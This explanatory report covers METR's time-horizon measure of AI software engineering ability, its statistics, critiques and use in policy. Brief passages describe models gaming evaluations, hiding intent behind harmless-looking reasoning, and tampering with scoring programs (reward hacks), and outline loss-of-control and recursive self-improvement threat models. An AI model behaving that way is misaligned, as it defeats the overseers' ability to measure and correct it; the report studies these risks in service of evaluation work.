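# Measuring AI software engineering skill as a basis for policy

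## Why evaluators measure software engineering skill

Software engineering evaluations test how well an AI system can write, repair or operate computer programs. Companies, researchers and governments use them to follow the progress of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Many people who read the results want to know whether this system, or the next one, is dangerous enough to justify holding back a release, tightening security around a model, passing a law or taking some other action. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) described a dilemma for policymakers. Rules made before anyone understands the risks may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but rules that come slowly may leave a lot of risk in place, and research alone could take decades to settle the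 matter. Decision-makers therefore want a measurement they can use now, and the best-known one mostly tests programming.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called a scaffold. In a typical run, the scaffold gives the model its instructions and the state of a computer, the model chooses an action, such as running a command, and the scaffold returns the result to the model for the next round. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Models fail most of a benchmark's tasks at first, but developers improve them, and eventually the benchmark becomes saturated, which means that models solve so many of the tasks that it no longer gives an upper bound on their ability.

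### METR and the companies it tests

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its "time horizon" measures an agent's ability by the length of task the agent should complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the organisation in 2022. It grew out of evaluation work at the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that the group would become independent. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reports that by April 2026 METR had only about 30 people, but its time-horizon chart was being read on Wall Street as well as by AI researchers.

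METR says it aims to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. Nearly all of its funding comes from donations, from sources including the Audacious Project, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies.

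METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. Its home page lists 22 assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this dependence biases the results. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. A captured reviewer would probably not have published that. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now had roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams. Some experts worry that companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings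 but can require narrow redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore often cannot check METR's reasons, even when it publicly disagrees with a company.

### Three reasons for testing software work

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025 and published in January 2026, METR researcher David Rein gave three reasons why his organisation, whose concern is loss of control, measures software skill. The skill bears directly on the threats METR fears most, AI developers are themselves aiming at it, and a program can score the work automatically. Rein called the argument from developers' aims the sketchiest of the three.

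The argument from relevance is the most important for policy, and it holds up fairly well. The scenarios that worry METR depend on what AI can do in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, so a test of creative fiction would be of little use in assessing them. Some of the harder tasks closely resemble the work involved in those scenarios. In one, the agent must repair a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled, which takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours to do decently. Another asks for a collision in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm (two inputs that produce the same output), and Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, remarked that this does not look much like AI research. METR's *Resources*, an early guide to its evaluations, conceded that the tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and measured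 something more like an ability to do professional engineering and research unaided. That ability is reasonable to measure, but the tests' relevance then depends on whether it carries over to the dangerous scenarios, which someone still has to show.

If AI companies put most of their effort into coding, coding tests measure AI where it is probably improving fastest. This makes them useful for early warning but less suitable for judging how good AI is in general, and Rein accepted the objection that the results may overstate general ability. He replied that if the methods that work for software are general, extending them to other jobs is largely a matter of commercial effort. His evidence was mixed. When METR compared nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, it found broadly similar rates of improvement, but the level of ability differed. Rein recalled a time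 horizon of a couple of minutes on tasks that involve clicking around an ordinary operating system, at a time when the best models managed about two hours on METR's mostly text-only suite. He said he did not really understand why.

Evaluators measure software engineering skill partly because its tasks can be scored automatically, which makes tests cheap and repeatable but also limits which tasks are included. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, one of the harsher critiques, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgments. Open-ended work is common in workplaces, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, that goals shift, and that people can disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. One of Rein's colleagues would not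 rate any of METR's tasks as messy, because they all come with instructions and a scoring function.

Automatic scoring and developers' aims are not independent reasons for measuring software engineering skill. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. A program that can check answers can be used both to score a benchmark and to assign rewards in training. Models are therefore likely to improve fastest on the tasks that evaluators find easiest to score. Rein considered it an open question whether the gains spread to work that no program can check.

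METR has since started to test it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update on public models, includes some judgment tasks, whose results experts must assess. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and in the first, METR's researchers were judging how useful the evaluations were to themselves. Still, the models lagged on the kind of task where the argument about scoring implies they would.

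How much this matters depends on how easily AI research itself can be checked. Much of it produces a number, such as a model's error rate, but choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing time does not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into producing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect the work on ideas. It also cites an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Research taste may therefore be within reach of AI systems, but coding tests don't measure it.

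### How AI could speed up AI research

METR worries most about AI R&D acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems are doing the research and development. In Rein's account, developers make better models by combining compute (processing power and the hardware that supplies it), data and skilled labour. If AI systems can take over the labour, a company no longer has to find and hire more researchers. Chan and colleagues add that the company could run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computers allow, around the clock and much faster than people work. The next model would then arrive sooner and do a larger share of the work on its successor, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

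Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each turn of the loop leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next. Chan and colleagues describe this as an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The need grows when agents produce more code and experiments, and when each decision to train a model could bring a bigger jump in ability. A company with fewer human researchers also has fewer people to review the work, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

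Rein was concerned that the tests could fail. A model that understands how its developers evaluate it, and whose goals differ from theirs, might game the evaluation or write harmless-looking reasoning while working towards something else. A company in the middle of a sprint might not notice. He also mentioned the danger that one organisation could pull far ahead of everyone else and gain a great deal of power, even if no AI misbehaves.

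None of this is inevitable. Agents leave detailed logs, they can be watched continuously in a way human employees would not accept, and automating routine coding could free researchers to do more reviewing. Chan and colleagues treat the net effect on oversight as an open empirical question, but they suspect that safety research will be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If so, the bias towards checkable work would do more harm here, because AI that is good at tasks a program can score would speed up the building of stronger models more than the work of making them safe.

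The main doubt about this mechanism is that progress depends on more than labour. Suppose a project takes twenty days, ten of human work and ten of waiting for training runs. AI that did the human work instantly would double the pace, but after that, extra talent would not help without more computers. Rein allowed that compute and data might hold progress back even if the supply of talent grew by several orders of magnitude. After its review of Anthropic, METR reported no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months. This does not settle the doubt, because the finding covers only one company over one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also notes that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the work and that METR had no confidence in the conclusion.

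Filan raised a similar worry about skills. If self-improvement requires five abilities, an AI with four of them is very different from one with all five, and a benchmark might test only those four. Rein thought the concern was legitimate, and his best answer was that performance on a varied set of tasks should correlate with abilities that METR does not test directly. METR could check this by testing models on tasks that differ systematically from its usual ones, but it had not done so at the time of the interview. The judgment tasks of November 2026 are a step toward such a test.

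### Measuring the present and forecasting

Whether AI systems can already speed up research is a separate question from whether they will in 2030. Rein said METR tries to answer both and finds even the present hard to assess, with its own staff disagreeing about how good current systems are. Forecasting also requires assuming that whatever has been driving progress will continue. Rein thinks of the time-horizon trend as something close to an economic model, in which competing firms invest money and compute under various constraints. If investors stopped paying for ever larger data centres, the trend could slow without anyone having hit a scientific limit. A new way of building models could also speed it up or slow it down.

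There is also no agreed time horizon at which acceleration begins. Rein's rough marker was 40 hours, a working week, because at that point people might plausibly hand whole weeks of work to an AI. He became less sure of it because METR later ran an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In spring 2026, a reporter asked METR's researchers, who work in the same office on the same data, how likely an "intelligence explosion" was to begin that year. Their answers in The Indian Express ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

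### From a test score to a decision

Using a benchmark to make a decision requires four inferences: from a test score to real software work, from software work to AI research, from research to risk, and from risk to action. Strong evidence for one inference does not support the others.

To learn what scores imply about real work, researchers need to observe people doing their jobs with AI and see whether they would accept what it produces. The experiment that unsettled Rein is the standard warning against relying on people's own impressions, because the programmers wrongly believed the tools had made them faster. To learn what skill at software implies about skill at research, researchers need records from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports uneven results. The company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but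 in 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

Inferring risk from an AI system's research ability requires yet another kind of evidence, covering bottlenecks, oversight and propensity (what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do). Rein asked whether risk is at its "maximum" once AI systems can do AI research very effectively, and answered that it probably isn't, because people will still monitor the systems and restrict what they can do. METR's own work has also moved in this direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally and examined the risk that they might operate outside their developers' control.

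The last step also requires a value judgment, since two people can agree on the size of a risk and disagree about what is worth giving up to reduce it. Some AI companies have tried to settle part of this in advance with if-then commitments, in which they promise to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Karnofsky compares these commitments to a rough first version of a product that a company releases early and expects to revise. Someone still has to decide which test results would count as reaching the stated level.

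## How task length is turned into a trend

To measure time horizons, METR builds tasks of very different lengths and times skilled people doing them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Plotting the time horizons of many models against their release dates gives the trend.

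Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed comparing models on a scale of human working time because scores on ordinary benchmarks have no common unit. A model that gets 70% on one test and 30% on another may have done better on the second, if the second is hard enough. Models also saturate individual benchmarks quickly, so researchers had no single scale on which to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, from 2024.

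### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems that take about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), so that it could also measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step that takes between one and 30 seconds.

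One of the shortest tasks is a multiple-choice question that asks which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run. One file name ends in ".sh", and a programmer answers in about three seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to write custom code for a graphics processor to make a program that tests trades on past data run about 30 times faster without losing any functions.

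These tasks differ in kind as well as in length. Picking out the shell script takes a little knowledge but no ability to act, while speeding up the trading program takes many rounds of writing, testing and fixing code. METR puts both on one scale, which works only if the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI.

Each task consists of instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. If a task is not scored simply as pass or fail, METR sets a threshold for success. Someone has completed each task at least once, so METR knows they are all possible. METR keeps most tasks private so that developers do not train models on them, by accident or on purpose. It also groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to each task in a large family. An agent that can make a three-by-three crossword can probably make a five-by-five one, so the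 second success adds little information.

### Timing people

METR gets the human baseline for most tasks by paying contractors to attempt them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts current values, these are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent.

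METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one contractor needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale that counts in doublings, because two hours is one doubling from one hour and one doubling from four. It also reduces the influence of one very slow contractor. In a note on the method's limitations, which METR published nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary means would raise the averages by about 25%.

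Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded. METR leaves the failures out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to how long the task takes. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take more than six hours, and the note's author accepts that accounting for this would lengthen the measured times. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took during quality checks.

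The horizon also depends on which people are timed. A top engineer at an AI company would finish the tasks sooner than METR's contractors, so the same agent with the same successes would get a shorter horizon. The note's author thinks that different conventions about human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency matters most. That is sensible for measuring growth, but it works less well for policy, because a rule that sets a fixed number of hours would have to specify which people's times it refers to.

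### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, looking for its best performance by choosing a suitable scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to ability. Evaluators call this stage elicitation. METR then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for the original work.

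An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, though the thousand or so runs could in theory be done in about a day. The delay comes from broken equipment, tasks that need repair and the search for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR looks for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide whether to change the score.

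### From success rates to hours

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them, with *t* as the human time:

log-odds of success = α − β · log2(*t*)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely, and positive when success is likelier. The term log2(*t*) goes up by one each time the task gets twice as long, so β is the amount by which the log-odds fall with every doubling. If *t* is in minutes, α is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task. At the 50% horizon the left side of the equation is zero, which means that α equals β · log2(*t*), and therefore:

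50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

Kwa and colleagues adapted this from item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists normally use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from test-takers' answers. METR instead uses the time a task takes a human, and assumes that each doubling of that time raises the difficulty for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

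An imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.6 has an α of about 4.74. Each halving of task length raises the log-odds of success by 0.6. The agent's predicted success rate is 65% on two-hour tasks, 77% on one-hour tasks and 35% on eight-hour tasks. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Reaching that from four hours takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to one and log-odds of about 4.6, which takes 7.7 halvings, so the 99% horizon is about 1.2 minutes.

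A β of 0.6 is realistic because it gives almost exactly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If an agent has a published 50% horizon of four hours, someone who needs it to succeed four times out of five would have to keep it to tasks of under an hour.

The 1.2-minute figure should not be taken as a measurement. METR does not publish 99% horizons, for good reasons. An agent that is 99% reliable fails about once in a hundred attempts, so METR might not see a single failure in a few dozen tasks of similar length. The note's author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contained in January 2026. With less variety, METR could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in actual use.

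The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them had broken scoring, no model could get above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

This leaves many users without the information they most need. The note's author points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, since those two trends are so alike.

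That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The curve has only two parameters, so METR cannot fit its upper and lower parts separately. If the imaginary agent got better only at very long tasks, the fitted curve would become flatter, perhaps with a 50% horizon of 260 minutes and a β of 0.5. The 80% horizon would then fall from 48 minutes to 38, even though the agent had not become worse at any task. The note's author would prefer a more flexible curve but says that METR had too few tasks to support one. A more flexible curve would also take longer to fit, and METR already fits about 300,000 logistic curves, mostly to calculate its margins of error.

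### What a four-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures task length by how long the work takes people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with a four-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person four hours in much less time. Completing many short tasks does not give an agent a long horizon either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. Its longer tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

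Agents fail many tasks below their horizon and succeed at some above it, so Epoch AI's summary is also mistaken when it describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate at the horizon is therefore an average over tasks the agent consistently completes, tasks it consistently fails, and tasks where its results vary. Trying again after a failure will help a user on only some tasks.

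An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a full day's work in any job. According to the note, the gap that Rein described on visual computer-use tasks is a factor of 40 to 100, and the note's author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world is only about two minutes. Even in software, the length of a task does not always predict a model's success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. The price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and the note's author still does not know why there was no correlation.

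Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

The horizon does not convert into a share of jobs automated, and doubling it does not mean twice as much automation. Even if people had to step in half as often, the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To work out how much faster AI makes a researcher, METR would need to know how long that person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand.

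METR's contractors are new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make real repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintain the code. At that ratio, a two-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' results on these repairs fitted their measured horizons when the researchers used the contractors' times. An employer who compares an agent with experienced staff should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the published one.

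### From the first paper to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the growth rate, which was one doubling about every seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that this had possibly sped up to every four months in 2024. METR also tried other curves and found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a particular date.

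The slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the whole line on the chart without changing its slope. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

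An error that affected only the long tasks could distort the trend more, because the newest models' horizons depend on them. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. If METR consistently misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

By the start of 2026 the suite had become too easy. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January METR had released a larger version with 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, so Cunningham's concern still applied. The new version gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released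 since 2024. METR cautioned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was still about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR noted that the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was more than halfway to that figure in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out with about five hours. Cotra did not take the specific number literally.

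METR calculates a 95% confidence interval by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each sample. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite and how the runs turned out. According to the note, intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, and the intervals for older models in the table are based on that rule of thumb.

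| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | about half to double | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | about half to double | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about half to double | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | about half to double | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | METR |
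| Claude Opus 4.6 (Time Horizon 1.1) | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |

The intervals grew because the newest models failed few of METR's tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. When an agent solves many of the longest tasks, a few successes or failures can greatly shift the upper end of the interval. For Opus 4.5, the extra long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 brought the upper end down from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The gap widened again with Opus 4.6. The note's author had already written that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

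These intervals are too wide for a comparison of two models to give a good estimate of the speed of progress. The horizon rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, a doubling every three months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the doubling time would be about eight months, and at 66 hours it would be about six weeks. The uncertainty is a bit smaller than this range, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks tends to affect both models in the same direction. Still, the latest model beating the previous one is very weak evidence about the trend, and the note's author sees little point in caring whether the margin is 10% or 20%.

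On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. From then on, the chart could show policymakers that the best models had reached task lengths of roughly two working days, but not how far beyond that they had gone.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues was meant to extend the range of task lengths that could be measured. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models lagged. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.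 A working week is about the task length Rein had used, with growing doubt, as a rough marker for the start of acceleration.

The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The November figure of 3.6 months falls between the two rates METR published in January, which come to about 2.9 months for models released since 2024 and 4.3 months for those released since 2023. It therefore does not show that progress sped up during 2026. Most of the apparent acceleration had happened by January, and changing the starting year alone moved the January estimate by more than a month.

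## Errors in the tests and in the statistics

METR publishes the results of individual runs, so outsiders can redo its calculations under other assumptions. Several did in 2026, and most found that AI ability had grown at about the rate METR reports. They disagreed much more about how many hours to assign a given model, and some doubted that an hour means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

### A flat stretch in the scale

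METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026 two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, checked this with the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They tried two alternatives. The simpler one puts the human time *t* through a flexible function *f*:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log2(*t*))

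Here *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, and it never decreases. Every AI model has the same *f* and β, so only α represents a model's ability.

The fuller alternative also gives each task its own difficulty, which the statisticians infer from which AI models solve it. A task's length then predicts only the average difficulty of tasks that long, and a particular task can be much easier or harder. This version also allows for agents' tendency to get the same result each time they try a task. All of an agent's runs on a task agreed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

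To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian held back a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted each equation to the rest and predicted the held-back results. Both alternatives were more accurate than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the three curves nearly coincided for the strongest models.

The straight line fit poorly in that range because 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. So a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. The exceptions are mostly among models of the GPT-4 era, and they would most mislead someone comparing today's progress with progress in those years.

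The chart as a whole still holds up quite well. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores α and plotted them, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight line is based on results from the whole suite, so one flat stretch has little effect on the ranking of the models or the rough distances between them. METR may have plotted a good measure of ability but labelled it with hours that don't quite fit.

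Human time could become a worse measure of difficulty in future. METR's 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length after that. If it rises more slowly, a small improvement could move a model from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon, while if it rises faster, horizons could stall even as models keep improving. This already matters because METR's November update added much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time next to the horizons.

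Their check covers only part of construct validity (whether a test measures the quality its users care about), because they assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate.

### Errors in the human times

METR had no usable human completion time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst estimated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

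Errors like these partly cancel in the middle of the scale, but not at the top. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose length someone overestimated, and the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks. The analyst tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the analyst could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered them by 10 to 15%.

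A November 2026 re-analysis by ErnestScribbler on the forum LessWrong found an error in the opposite direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its times, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. These corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

A systematic error would be worse for the horizons. ErnestScribbler calculates that every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than the intended professional by about as much as individuals differ from one another. A 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28, but the doubling time would not change.

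ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, because only METR has the data. ErnestScribbler has asked for it. If METR did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are for the typical professional, because stronger people finish sooner, and the newest models would get horizons that are too short. For example, if the chart shows growth from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, the doubling time is four months. If the long tasks take twice as long as METR thinks, the growth was from one hour to 32 hours, and the doubling time was 3.2 months.

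Errors in human times have changed the slope before. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and got a shorter doubling time than on their own tasks. They attributed the difference to the benchmark's time estimates rather than to faster progress.

### The choice of curve

METR's analyst also tried 11 other ways of fitting success rates to task length on data from Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite. Among reasonable methods, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

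The cause was a few failures on very easy tasks. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a trivial task, so when a strong model fails one, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A model can therefore get a longer horizon by failing easy tasks, which is undesirable in a measure of ability. METR points out that the results mostly stay inside the published confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

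Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth models to the same data. They fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Exponential growth fit the data better than the other curves that Kwa and colleagues tried, but a curve that has looked exponential so far could still bend later, so a good fit to seven years of data is weak support for a forecast of any particular date in 2028.

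### Reliability and the risk of failure during a task

When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the range METR's test can measure, people worried that AI had outgrown the test. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of headroom. He was right about 80%, since *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, gives the model's time horizon on METR's chart as four hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%.

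METR has too few tasks to measure a 95% or 99% horizon, so anyone who wants one has to extrapolate. The result depends on how an agent's hazard, which is its risk of failing in the next moment if it has not failed yet, changes as it works. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and all tasks of the same length are equally hard. If the hazard is constant, the agent's 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time already worked, the 99% horizon is about 29 minutes.

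Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at a given moment if it hasn't failed already, is roughly constant. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. He later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through its first hour would be less likely to fail in the next, which would reassure anyone who leaves an agent to work alone.

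*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a half-life of eight hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. Within each task the hazard is constant. The agent succeeds at about 71% of one-hour tasks, 55% of two-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as success rates at successive points in a single long task would conclude that the agent has a 29% risk of failing in the first hour, 23% in the second and about 10% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes at long tasks are on easy ones.

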